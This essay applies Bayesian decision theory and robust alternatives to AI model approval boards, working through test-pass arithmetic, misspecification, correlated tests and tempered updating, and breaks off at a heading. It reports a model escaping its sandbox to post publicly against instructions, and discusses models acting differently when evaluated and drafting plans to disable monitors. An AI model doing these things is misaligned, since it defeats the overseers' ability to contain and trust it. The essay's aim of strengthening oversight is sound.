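# When AI oversight should depart from Bayesian updating

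## What does an overseer decide, and how would Bayes' rule settle it?

AI oversight means deciding whether an AI system may run, and under what limits. The overseer can be a person, a team, an institution or another program. It can approve the system, restrict it, pause it or investigate further, and it nearly always has to choose on uncertain evidence, such as test results and logs of past behaviour. Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence. Together with a judgement of how bad each kind of mistake would be, the revised probability is enough to determine the decision.

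The Bayesian recipe's guarantees hold only if the overseer has described the evidence correctly. Statisticians and decision theorists have developed alternatives that update more slowly, cap the weight of a single result, plan for the worst case or monitor a system continuously. These rules can protect an overseer whose description is wrong, but they cause delays and false alarms. To judge whether the protection is worth it, the overseer has to know what the Bayesian recipe would have done.

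### A board with a model to approve

Suppose a developer's review board must approve or hold a new model. The model may have a hidden tendency to do something dangerous, such as bypass security controls when that would help it finish a task. The board considers two hypotheses, that the model is dangerous and that it is safe.

Real decisions have roughly this shape but involve more people. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the company's board oversees the result. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, in August 2026 the company had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*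 (2026) lists several kinds of evidence: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

The imaginary board has something simpler, a set of ten tests. It believes that a safe model passes every test and that a dangerous one has an independent 50% chance of passing each. Before testing, it assigns a 10% probability, called the prior, to the model being dangerous. The model then passes all ten tests.

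### From ten passes to a probability

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The board also needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. For a single pass this is 0.5 divided by 1, or one half. Bayes' rule then reads:

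posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, expressed here as odds. The board starts at odds of 1 to 9. One pass lowers them to 1 to 18, and a second lowers them to 1 to 36. Because the tests are independent, the board can multiply their likelihood ratios. Ten passes have a joint likelihood ratio of one half to the tenth power, or 1/1,024, which lowers the starting odds to 1 to 9,216, a probability of about 0.011%.

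A failure would have changed the board's estimate far more. The board believes that safe models never fail, so one failed test would make the likelihood ratio infinite and raise the probability that the model is dangerous to 1. Few boards would keep that belief after a failure, partly because graders make mistakes, but the Bayesian calculation would still use it.

### From a probability to an action

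Whether a posterior of 0.011% is low enough to approve the model depends on the losses. Suppose a delay gives the developer a loss of 1 unit, whether or not the model is dangerous, while releasing a dangerous model gives a loss of 100 and releasing a safe one gives none. Holding a safe model is then 1 unit worse than approving it. This difference is C_F, the cost of a false alarm. Approving a dangerous model is 99 units worse than holding it, because holding it still incurs the 1-unit loss from delay. This difference is C_M, the cost of a miss.

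Write p for the probability that the model is dangerous. Measured against the right choice in each case, the expected loss from approving is p × C_M, and the expected loss from holding is (1 − p) × C_F. The board should hold when approving has the higher expected loss:

p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold, which is 1% when C_F = 1 and C_M = 99. Before testing, the probability is 10%, so the board should hold. Four passes lower it to about 0.7%, which is already enough for approval. After ten passes it is far below the threshold, so the board approves.

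This reasoning isn't specific to AI. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the threshold for automated classifiers in general and notes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. Likewise, a board that holds a model it thinks is 95% likely to be safe is neither irrational nor especially timid. Elkan also warns that people often measure different costs from different baselines without noticing. A board could easily make this mistake by forgetting that holding a dangerous model also causes a delay, and would then set C_M to 100 instead of 99. The error is harmless at these numbers, but it would matter if the delay were nearly as bad as the harm.

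Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor compares the expected utility of treating a patient with that of not treating, and treats once the probability of disease passes the point where the two are equal. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of ordering another test and derives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and testing, the other between testing and treating at once. The review board must also weigh the benefit of another test against the loss from running it, and in the example that benefit shrinks quickly. After four passes, a fifth test would cut the expected loss by about 0.34 units, a third of the loss from a delay. After nine passes, a tenth would cut it by about 0.01 units. If running a test causes a greater loss than that, the board should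 have stopped earlier.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to the approval of AI models (red-teaming is the attempt to provoke harmful behaviour before release). It uses the rule to work out how strong the evidence must be, which depends only on the prior odds and the ratio of the two losses. For the board in the example, the odds must fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. Four passes lower them by a factor of 16, which is enough.

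C_F deserves more attention than it usually gets in safety discussions, because it includes the good the model would have done. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) asks when an imperfectly aligned system is aligned enough to be given decisions, and argues that its greater accuracy or reach can make delegation rational in expectation. A high C_F raises the threshold for holding, so a board that leaves out the forgone benefits will hold too often by its own standards.

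### What the answer rests on

The approval depends on five inputs, which are not equally important: the prior, the harm from each kind of error, the pass rate of safe models, the pass rate of dangerous models, and the independence of the tests.

The prior hardly matters in this case, though an outsider would probably challenge it first. If the board had started at 90% instead of 10%, ten passes would still have lowered the probability to about 0.9%, just under the threshold. The costs could also change a lot without changing the decision, since C_M would have to exceed 9,216 times C_F to reverse it.

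The decision is sensitive to the pass rate of dangerous models. If they pass each test 90% of the time, ten passes leave a 3.7% probability that the model is dangerous, and the board should hold. The decision flips at a pass rate of about 79%. It is just as sensitive to the assumption that the tests are independent. If the ten tests are ten wordings of one test, so that a dangerous model passes all or none, then ten passes are only as informative as one. The odds that the model is dangerous are then 1 to 18, a probability of 5.3%, and the board should again hold.

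So the approval depends mostly on how often the tests catch a dangerous model, and boards tend to know little about that. Kaur explains that this can be measured with a positive control, which means running the tests on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and counting how often they catch it. Laboratories routinely build such models, but Kaur finds that almost none report the resulting detection rate. If a model behaves differently when it infers that it is being evaluated, the tests will catch it less often than they caught the reference model. Kaur also points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last answer, has run only one independent trial.

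The board's tests also distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones unrealistically well. Kaur considers a regulator who treats an unsafe release as a hundred times worse than a delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. Seven passes on the board's tests would satisfy this regulator. But if the tests are ordinary prompts, and an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 while an acceptable model does so half as often, the regulator needs 915 prompts in a row without a harmful answer. If the unsafe model's rate is 1 in 10,000, and the acceptable model's is still half that, the number rises to 92,097. Clean results are weak evidence about rare harms, and Bayes' rule accounts for this correctly as long as the overseer uses the right rates.

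OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that shows how the rates can be wrong. In limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods did things that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In one instance, it was told to post only to Slack but spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post a result to a public code repository. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. In the terms of the example, a model with this tendency would have passed the old tests nearly every time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was close to 1 and a clean record was almost no evidence. A board that had entered one half for that pass rate would have done the arithmetic correctly and still reached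 a confident and badly wrong posterior. Statisticians call this error misspecification, which means that none of the overseer's hypotheses correctly describes how the evidence arises.

Using the threshold also requires calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* gives a medical example in which, of 100 patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a risk of x%, close to x have the disease. Similarly, about 1 in 100 of the models that a review board rates at 1% should turn out to be dangerous, but no board reviews enough models to check this. Automated detectors process far more cases, so researchers can measure their calibration. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) evaluates a detector of alignment failures on 31 benchmarks. The detector's probabilities are close to the observed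 frequencies when all the benchmarks are pooled. Within a single benchmark, it ranks cases well, but its average probability typically differs from the true share of failures by 12.5 percentage points, because that share varies between benchmarks. An error of that size might be tolerable if the threshold for action is 50%, but it is too large for a reliable comparison with a threshold of 1%.

### Where caution can enter

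A board that is uneasy about approving after ten passes can respond in three ways. It can change the inputs by choosing a more pessimistic prior or more pessimistic likelihoods. It can change the update so that the same evidence moves the odds less. Or it can lower the action threshold. The table applies one example of each to the same ten passes.

| Where caution enters | What the board does | Probability of danger after ten passes | Action threshold | Passes needed to approve |
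|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Keeps the original numbers | 0.011% | 1% | 4 |
| Inputs | Assumes that a dangerous model passes each test 90% of the time | 3.7% | 1% | 23 |
| Update | Counts each pass as a quarter of a pass | 1.9% | 1% | 14 |
| Action threshold | Sets C_M at 9,999 instead of 99 | 0.011% | 0.01% | 11 |

All three changes turn the approval into a hold, so someone who saw only the decision could not tell which one a board had made. The board that raised the loss it assigns to approving an unsafe model needs only one more passed test before it approves, while the board that distrusts its tests needs thirteen more. The boards also report different probabilities that the model is safe. The board that raised the loss still believes, and reports, that the model is almost certainly safe.

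A rule is non-Bayesian in the strict sense if it takes the stated prior and likelihoods and produces a belief or an action other than the one that Bayes' rule and expected loss would give. Changing the update is therefore non-Bayesian. Changing the prior, the likelihoods or the costs is not, because Bayes' rule does not determine those inputs, and a board with pessimistic inputs can still apply it correctly. Changing the threshold is non-Bayesian only when the new threshold does not follow from the stated costs. A board that states costs of 1 and 99 but holds everything above 0.01% is non-Bayesian, while a board that uses that threshold because it sincerely puts C_M at 9,999 is not.

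Counting each pass as a quarter of a pass gives exactly the posterior that ordinary Bayesian updating would give if dangerous models passed each test 84% of the time. Whether the board is departing from Bayes' rule or merely has a low opinion of its tests therefore depends on the likelihoods it wrote down, which is a good reason to write them down. If the board thinks the pass rate is 84%, it should say so, and it can then check the figure against a positive control. A discount makes more sense when the board suspects that its description is wrong but cannot say how.

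Many of the rules that statisticians call robust, meaning that they still perform tolerably when the assumptions fail, change two of the three places at once, the update and the action. *Tailored Bayes*, a method for medical risk models, builds the unequal losses from the two errors into the likelihood, so the posterior already reflects them. For classifiers, Elkan instead recommends learning the probabilities from the unaltered data and using the losses only to choose the action. This separation is practical for an oversight board because someone who weighs the errors differently, such as a regulator, can apply a different threshold to a plain posterior, but cannot easily do so once the board's losses are built into it.

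## Does fear of a costly mistake justify a different way of updating?

Most people who oversee AI systems would rather delay a safe model than release a dangerous one. Bayesians would object to building this preference into the probability of danger, because the threshold for action already reflects it. The review board treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and that is the only reason its threshold is 1% instead of 50%. If it also raises its probability of danger because a miss would be so bad, it counts the same preference twice.

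### Counting one fear twice

Suppose the board multiplies its odds of danger by 99, the ratio of the two losses, and then compares the result with the same 1% threshold. It now acts as though a miss were 9,801 (99 × 99) times as bad as a false alarm. Four passes are no longer enough for approval, and neither are ten. After ten passes, the plain odds of danger are 1 to 9,216. Multiplying by 99 raises them to about 1 to 93, a probability just over 1%, so the board holds. Yet by the board's own account of its tests and losses, the expected loss at that point is about 0.01 units for approving and almost 1 unit for holding.

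Multiplying the odds by 99 has the same effect as starting from odds of 11 to 1. The board wrote down a prior of 10% but is acting as if it had written 92%. If some members think the model is that likely to be dangerous, they should argue for that prior openly.

A board can build the losses from a mistake into its belief if it takes them out of its threshold. If it multiplies the odds by 99 and holds anything above 50%, it makes the same decisions as it would by leaving the odds alone and holding anything above 1%.

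A board that still feels uneasy at 0.7% may have understated the harm, in which case it can raise C_M. It can also raise C_M if it minds one disaster more than many delays that cost the same in total, because units of loss measure how much the overseer minds an outcome. In either case, a critic can dispute the new figure.

### Why free evidence should help

A board that inflates its beliefs also gives up a guarantee that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. For someone who maximises expected utility, deciding after seeing free evidence is at least as good in expectation as deciding now, and strictly better if the evidence might change the decision. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper.

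The proof is short. An overseer who decides now must pick one action for every possible test result. An overseer who looks first can pick a separate action for each result, and nothing stops it from picking the same one every time. Write g(e, a) for the expected loss of action a when the result is e, multiplied by the probability of e. Then

Σₑ minₐ g(e, a) ≤ minₐ Σₑ g(e, a)

The left side is the expected loss from looking first, and the right side is the expected loss from deciding now. Without tests, the review board holds and expects to lose 0.9 units. With four free tests, it approves only after four passes. A dangerous model passes all four 1 time in 16, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 1/16 × 99, or about 0.62. With ten tests, it is about 0.01. A single test does not reduce the expected loss, because the board would hold whether the model passed or failed.

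Now suppose the board considers a different model that it thinks is only 0.5% likely to be dangerous, and applies its multiplier of 99 only when it updates. Without a test it would approve, at an expected loss of about 0.5 units. Instead it runs one free test and the model passes. The probability should fall to 0.25%, but the board inflates it to 20% and holds. It would also have held after a failure, so its expected loss with the test is about 1 unit. By its own figures, the board would do better not to see the result, because running the test raises its expected loss by about half a unit.

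Skyrms makes the proof's assumptions explicit. Looking must not change the state of the world or the available actions. He illustrates this with a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, confirms that it is dry by lighting it. The overseer must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. And the decision theory must not treat choosing an act as evidence about the state. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false and that looking is rational only as a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. *Can free evidence be bad* argues that an overseer with a range of probabilities can also lose the guarantee.

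Oversight can fail to meet several of these conditions. If a developer retrains a model on the tests it failed, the board's results describe the earlier version. A board under pressure to launch may expect that it will approve a model on weak evidence because the tests found no problems, in which case it cannot be certain of its own later conduct.

The most important assumption here is that the expectation in Good's theorem uses the overseer's own likelihoods, which may be wrong. If the ten tests are ten wordings of one test, as in the earlier case, a dangerous model passes all of them half the time. The board believes that testing has cut its expected loss to 0.01 units, but the true figure is 0.1 × 1/2 × 99, or 4.95, more than five times the expected loss from holding without any tests. The free evidence therefore raised the board's expected loss, even though the board followed Bayes' rule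 exactly.

### Bets against a board that plans to deviate

A second argument for Bayesian updating concerns consistency. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone considers individually fair but that together guarantee them a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes how to construct one against a person who plans to update in any other way.

Suppose the board announces that if the model passes one test, it will put the probability of danger at 20%, although its own prior and likelihoods give 5.26%. A bookmaker offers to trade tickets that pay $100 if the model is dangerous. The board will sell one today for $5.26, with the sale void if the model fails the test. If the model passes, the board values the ticket at $20 and buys it back at that price, losing $14.74 whether or not the model is dangerous. The board thinks the model is 5% likely to fail,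 so it also accepts 74 cents today in return for paying the bookmaker $14.74 if that happens. Together, these trades lose the board $14 whether the model passes or fails.

Although nobody will actually bet against a review board, the hypothetical bets matter because they expose a conflict in the board's own evaluations. The board now assigns one probability to a system being dangerous if it passes, but plans to use a different probability once the system has passed.

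The argument counts only against adopting a deviant rule as a plan, because the bookmaker needs to know the rule in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this point to Bas van Fraassen. A board that sees a bizarre result, decides that its whole picture of the tests was wrong and starts again has not exposed itself to the bookmaker. A written safety policy is a plan, though, so the argument applies more to institutions than to people who improvise. It also applies to a board whose graders sometimes record a false pass. David Lewis's original theorem assumed that the evidence learned is true, but *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) extends the result to evidence that may be false.

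Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, show that consistency gives little protection when the likelihoods are wrong. An overseer who applies Bayes' rule to mistaken likelihoods is safe from bets that lose in every case, unless the overseer thinks a state possible after evidence that rules it out. But a bookmaker can still offer bets that lose on average in every state of the world. One application is to people who neglect correlation between pieces of evidence, as the review board did with its ten wordings.

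Before testing, that board would pay $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the model is dangerous. If the model then passed every test, the board would value such tickets at about a cent each and sell two at that price. It loses about $10 if the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, the board gains $90 when the model fails and loses about $110 when it passes. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average loss is again about $10. Catonini and Lanzani prove that only an overseer who updates consistently from a prior, using the correct likelihoods, avoids every such losing combination of bets. Their result is a reason to find out how the tests are related, but it doesn't support inflating the answer.

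### Good cautious rules are often Bayesian already

Abraham Wald's work of the 1940s, which includes *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), weakens a possible defense of worst-case rules, that they never use a prior and so complaints about inconsistent beliefs do not apply to them. Wald compared rules by their expected loss in each possible state. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Choosing an inadmissible rule therefore means passing up another rule that would reduce expected loss in some state without increasing it in any other.

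A decision rule is admissible if no other rule has an expected loss at least as low in every state and lower in some state. When there are finitely many states and losses are finite, every admissible rule is the Bayes rule for some prior. Conversely, every Bayes rule whose prior gives each state a positive probability is admissible. These results, called complete class theorems, imply that a cautious overseer using an admissible rule behaves as if it had a prior, even if it doesn't describe its method as Bayesian.

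The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* work through an example in which someone draws a ball from one of two urns and the decision maker must name the urn after seeing the ball's color. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, while urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Wrongly naming urn 2 loses 10 units, and wrongly naming urn 1 loses 6. A Bayesian who thinks the urns equally likely names urn 1 only if the ball is green. The expected loss of this rule is 3 if the ball came from urn 1 and 1.2 if it came from urn 2, an average of 2.1.

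The minimax rule minimises the worse of these two figures. It treats red and green in the same way but, on seeing blue, names urn 1 with probability 9/22. The expected loss is then about 2.18 whichever urn was used. This is also a Bayes rule for someone who gives urn 1 a prior of 6/11. That prior is called least favourable because the best rule's expected loss is highest under it. We can therefore ask whether a minimax overseer's implied prior is believable. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, think it often is not, and criticise Wald's minimax rule for treating every situation with extreme pessimism regardless of the evidence.

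Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, explain that the equivalence fails outside finite problems, even when the unknown state can be any point in ordinary finite-dimensional space. Under regularity conditions, admissible rules are then limits of Bayes rules, but such limits need not be admissible. This is probably a minor worry for oversight, because an unknown failure rate lies between 0 and 1. On bounded ranges like this, a close version of the equivalence holds if expected losses vary smoothly.

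Two other weaknesses matter more. First, admissibility is a weak requirement. The review board could hold every model forever and its rule would still be admissible, because any rule that sometimes approves a model after ten passes does worse if the model is dangerous. Second, the theorem takes as given the list of states and the probability of each result in each state. If the list omits the way the model actually fails, an admissible rule can perform terribly.

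### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

The argument so far depends on an overseer being able to form a probability before considering how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers of science have disputed this since the 1950s. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who certifies that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient should demand more evidence than someone whose error would be harmless.

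Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that Rudner had misdescribed the scientist's job. If accepting a hypothesis requires weighing how bad an error would be, then scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them, and leave each decision to whoever faces its consequences. One hypothesis bears on many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all.

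For the review board, Jeffrey's position means the test team reports 0.7% and does not declare the model safe. But it does not settle how the team should update that 0.7% on new evidence. Jeffrey later wrote in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that if being a Bayesian means always updating by Bayes' rule, he was not one. He reserved the name for those who choose the act with the highest expected utility.

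Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists need only assign probabilities, and objected that settling on a probability is a kind of acceptance. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted his argument but revives its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by considering the form in which they must report. A safety team whose reporting form offers only "low", "medium" and "high" has to round its estimate, and it is sensible to consider the harm that rounding the wrong way could do.

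Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, defends a larger role for values. She argues that the consequences of error should affect how much evidence is enough, including in choices made well before any final verdict, but must never substitute for evidence. A grader makes one of these early choices when reading an ambiguous transcript and deciding, for example, whether a model passes if it drafted a plan to disable its monitor and then dropped it.

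A Bayesian can partly answer this by recording the transcript as ambiguous and giving it its own likelihood ratio. Jeffrey's division of labour is a good ideal when the people who receive the results can use the extra detail. When they can't, Douglas seems right that someone has to choose a cut-off with the consequences in mind. The team should then publish the cut-off and estimate how often safe and dangerous models fall on each side of it. This lets it correct its later probabilities for a strict grader, which it can't do if nobody recorded how strict the grader was.

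### One probability, several decisions

Inflated beliefs do the most damage when an institution uses the same probability for more than one decision. After four passes, the plain probability that the model is dangerous is 0.7%, and the multiplier of 99 raises it to 41%. Suppose another team must decide whether to let staff use the model under close supervision, where a miss would be only nine times as bad as a false alarm and the threshold for blocking it is therefore 10%. The team would allow the model if it used the plain probability. If it used the inflated one, it would block the model because of harms that apply only to a public release.

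Inflating an estimate of danger can also lead to the riskier choice. If the company is deciding whether to replace an older model that another team honestly rates at 5%, the new model's inflated 41% will lead the company to keep the older one, even though the older one is about seven times as likely to be dangerous. The company will also assign its scarce auditors to the wrong model for the same reason.

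The inflation also compounds. If the testers, the safety team and the board each multiply the odds by ten to be careful, a probability of 0.011% after ten clean passes becomes about 10% by the final decision. This can happen without any of them knowing that the others did the same. The reported figure also no longer estimates a frequency, so comparing it with later outcomes won't show whether the tests or the multiplier were at fault.

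### What a departure has to show

Anyone proposing a departure from Bayes' rule should identify a failure that a better prior, likelihood or threshold cannot practicably fix. Fear of approving a dangerous model doesn't qualify, because a stricter threshold can account for it. Doubt about the tests often doesn't qualify either, because the likelihood can include it. Suppose the board can't tell whether dangerous models pass each test 50% or 90% of the time and gives the two rates equal weight. Ordinary Bayesian updating then leaves a 1.9% probability of danger after ten passes, which is still too high for approval, and the board needs 17 passes before it can approve the model.

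That repair requires someone to think of the 90% case. Watson and Holmes point out that minimising expected loss presumes a perfectly specified model, which no one has, though how much the errors matter depends on the decision. An overseer who treats skewed data as bell-shaped may estimate the average well but badly misjudge the chance that an outcome falls in a particular range. Strzalecki (2024) notes in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* that a behavioural economist considers it an error to give evidence less weight than Bayes' rule does, while a statistician may see it as a guard against a wrong model.

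The statistician's reason can justify a different way of updating. A board relying on OpenAI's old evaluations would have had no pass rate to enter for the long-running model's escape from its sandbox. Raising C_M would have required the model to pass the same uninformative tests a few more times before approval.

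## Is slower updating better when the tests are misunderstood?

When a board has misunderstood its tests, further testing often makes it more certain of the wrong answer. Statisticians and economists have proposed several slower ways of updating for this situation, but some of them only postpone the error. A simpler alternative to all of them is to find out how the tests are related.

### Where a wrong description leads

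In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved the basic result about updating under misspecification. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis predicts data from a given source. If p*(x) is the true probability of result x, and p(x) is its probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is

D(p* ‖ p) = Σₓ p*(x) log [p*(x) / p(x)]

The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gives every result its true probability, and large if the hypothesis gives a low probability to common results. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) restates Berk's theorem for an observer with a finite list of hypotheses and independent observations. The posterior settles on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, even if that hypothesis is a poor one, because the theorem requires only that the others are worse.

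The idea of the proof is that each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log odds. Over many observations, the average amount added approaches the difference between the two hypotheses' divergences, so the odds grow or shrink exponentially.

Suppose the review board allows for grading mistakes and assumes that safe models pass 99% of tests and dangerous ones 50%. The model under review is dangerous but passes 90%. Its true behaviour diverges less from the "safe" hypothesis (0.14) than from the "dangerous" one (0.37), so Bayesian updating converges on "safe". After 100 tests with ten failures, the board puts the probability of danger at about 1 in 46 billion. Yet a model that passed 99% of tests would have less than a one in ten million chance of failing ten or more out of 100. The posterior doesn't reveal this poor fit because it only compares the two hypotheses with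 each other, and ten failures are even less likely under the "dangerous" hypothesis, which predicts about 50. With these two hypotheses, the board will eventually become certain that any model with a pass rate above about 85% is safe.

Bayesian updating can produce great confidence in one of two hypotheses even when both are equally wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin and an observer who thinks it lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. In 400 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by 20 or more about a third of the time. A difference of 20 gives odds of more than a trillion to one in favour of one hypothesis over the other.

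The closest hypothesis may also be wrong about what the overseer cares about most, as Watson and Holmes warned about bell curves fitted to skewed data. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, calculate that the true probability of a result six standard deviations from the mean can be 14 million times what the fitted curve implies. They admit that this case is almost perversely extreme, since a modest amount of data would reveal it. A distribution that looks normal in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails is harder to detect, and an overseer worried about rare disasters needs to get the tails right.

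### Ten tests that count as two

The board also assumed that its tests were independent, and ten wordings of one test would be an extreme violation. Real test suites probably fall somewhere in between. Let r be the correlation between the results of any two tests on a dangerous model, so that r is 0 for independent tests and 1 for copies of a single test. A common approximation treats n such tests as

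n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which falls more slowly as n grows if the measurements tend to err together.

With r = 0.5, the ten tests count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Their likelihood ratio is one half to the power 1.8, about 0.28, instead of 1/1,024. The odds of danger fall only from 1:9 to about 1:32, a probability of 3.1%. This exceeds the 1% threshold, so the board should hold the model it was about to approve. The decision changes from approve to hold when r reaches about 0.21. At r = 0.5, more tests of the same kind cannot justify approval, because they never count as more than two tests, and the probability of danger therefore cannot fall below 2.7%.

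Raising the original likelihood ratio of 1/1,024 to the power 0.18 also gives 3.1%. This is tempered updating, in which the overseer raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Strzalecki derives it from a compromise between staying close to the prior (measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence) and favouring hypotheses that fit the data. Giving the two aims equal weight produces Bayes' rule. Someone who doesn't fully trust the likelihoods gives the fit a smaller weight, which becomes the exponent.

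The correlation formula is only an approximation, because it describes the variance of an average pass rate, while the board needs the probability that a dangerous model passes all ten tests. That probability can differ between two populations of dangerous models with the same correlation. Suppose half of the dangerous models either pass every test or fail every test, with equal chances, while the other half have an independent 50% chance of passing each test. The correlation is 0.5, about 25% of dangerous models pass all ten, and the posterior is 2.7%. Suppose instead that each dangerous model has its own pass rate, drawn from a U-shaped distribution (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half), so that many rates are near 0 or 1. The correlation is again 0.5, but about 18% pass all ten and the posterior is 1.9%. The board should hold in both cases, but the difference matters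 if it plans to run more tests. In the second population, 39 clean passes in total would be enough for approval, while no number would be enough in the first.

Tempering discounts failed tests as much as passed ones. Suppose a model is already in use and the board puts its probability of danger at 0.1%. With the 1% grading error, a failed test is 50 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so one failure should raise the probability to 4.8% and lead to a restriction. With an exponent of 0.18, the factor of 50 shrinks to 2, the probability rises only to 0.2%, and the model stays in use. An overseer who tempers because clean passes are correlated therefore needs a separate reason to apply the same exponent to failures. Capping the weight of a single result has a similar problem.

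### Choosing the exponent

Grünwald and van Ommen ran the best-known experiments in which tempering repairs a Bayesian analysis. They simulated a regression problem, in which a statistician predicts an outcome from candidate variables, and only the first four variables mattered. For about half of the data points, chosen by coin toss, all the variables and the outcome were exactly zero. The remaining points had ordinary random noise. The statistician's only mistake was to assume that the noise was equally large for every data point. The analysis averaged over models with 0 to 50 variables, and later up to 100.

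In a comparison experiment where the noise really was constant, standard Bayesian averaging did very well. With the noiseless points included, it favoured models with many useless variables, predicted badly and overstated its accuracy. Its average squared error over the first 100 observations was about three times that of the best model on the list. It eventually recovered, but took longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. The noiseless points lie exactly on the line that the statistician should find, so they look like the most helpful data.

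Their explanation is that a blend of hypotheses can behave quite differently from each of its members. Bayesian averaging gave good probability forecasts throughout, because a blend of bad models matched the uneven noise better than any single model could. But no individual model in the blend was close to the best one, which made predictions of the outcome worse. This failure matters less to an overseer who wants only probability forecasts than to one who wants to know which hypothesis is true.

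The repair, called SafeBayes, chooses the exponent from the data. For each candidate exponent between 1 and 1/256, the algorithm goes through the observations in order. Before each one, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations. It then calculates the average penalty for predicting the next observation with a hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened. SafeBayes chooses the exponent with the smallest total penalty. Because it scores the hypotheses one at a time instead of scoring their blend, it penalises a posterior that predicts well only by mixing bad hypotheses.

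SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the noise assumption was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. Choosing the exponent by ordinary Bayesian methods failed because those methods evaluate the faulty model using its own assumptions. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their setting as "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to determine whether similar failures occur in real data.

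SafeBayes would not have helped the review board. However many tests the model has passed, the penalty on the next pass is proportional to the remaining probability that the model is dangerous, because the "safe" hypothesis predicts a pass with certainty. The penalty is smallest when that probability falls fastest, so the algorithm picks an exponent of 1, which is Bayes' rule. This would happen even if the ten tests were ten wordings of the same test, because a single model's unbroken record doesn't show how often dangerous models pass every test.

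*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested SafeBayes and three other ways of choosing the exponent by how often a nominal 95% range contained the target value. Under mild misspecification, all four generally worked. When the noise in a regression varied strongly with one of the variables, only the ranges from Syring and Martin's method still contained the target 95% of the time. That method repeatedly resamples the data and adjusts the exponent until 95% of the resulting ranges contain the original estimate. SafeBayes often chose too large an exponent, which made its ranges too narrow.

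In another experiment, Wu and Martin estimated how much a medical measurement must improve before patients feel better. They used a logistic curve of the wrong shape, and when the misspecification was severe, none of the four methods came close to 95% coverage. The exponent mainly controls how wide the posterior is, so adjusting it does little to correct a posterior centred in the wrong place. The approach that worked dropped the logistic curve and built the posterior directly from the number of patients that each cut-off misclassified, with the exponent set by resampling. The equivalent for an overseer would be to measure directly how often the test suite misclassifies known models, instead of inferring danger from a doubtful theory of pass rates.

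### Slower evidence and slower belief

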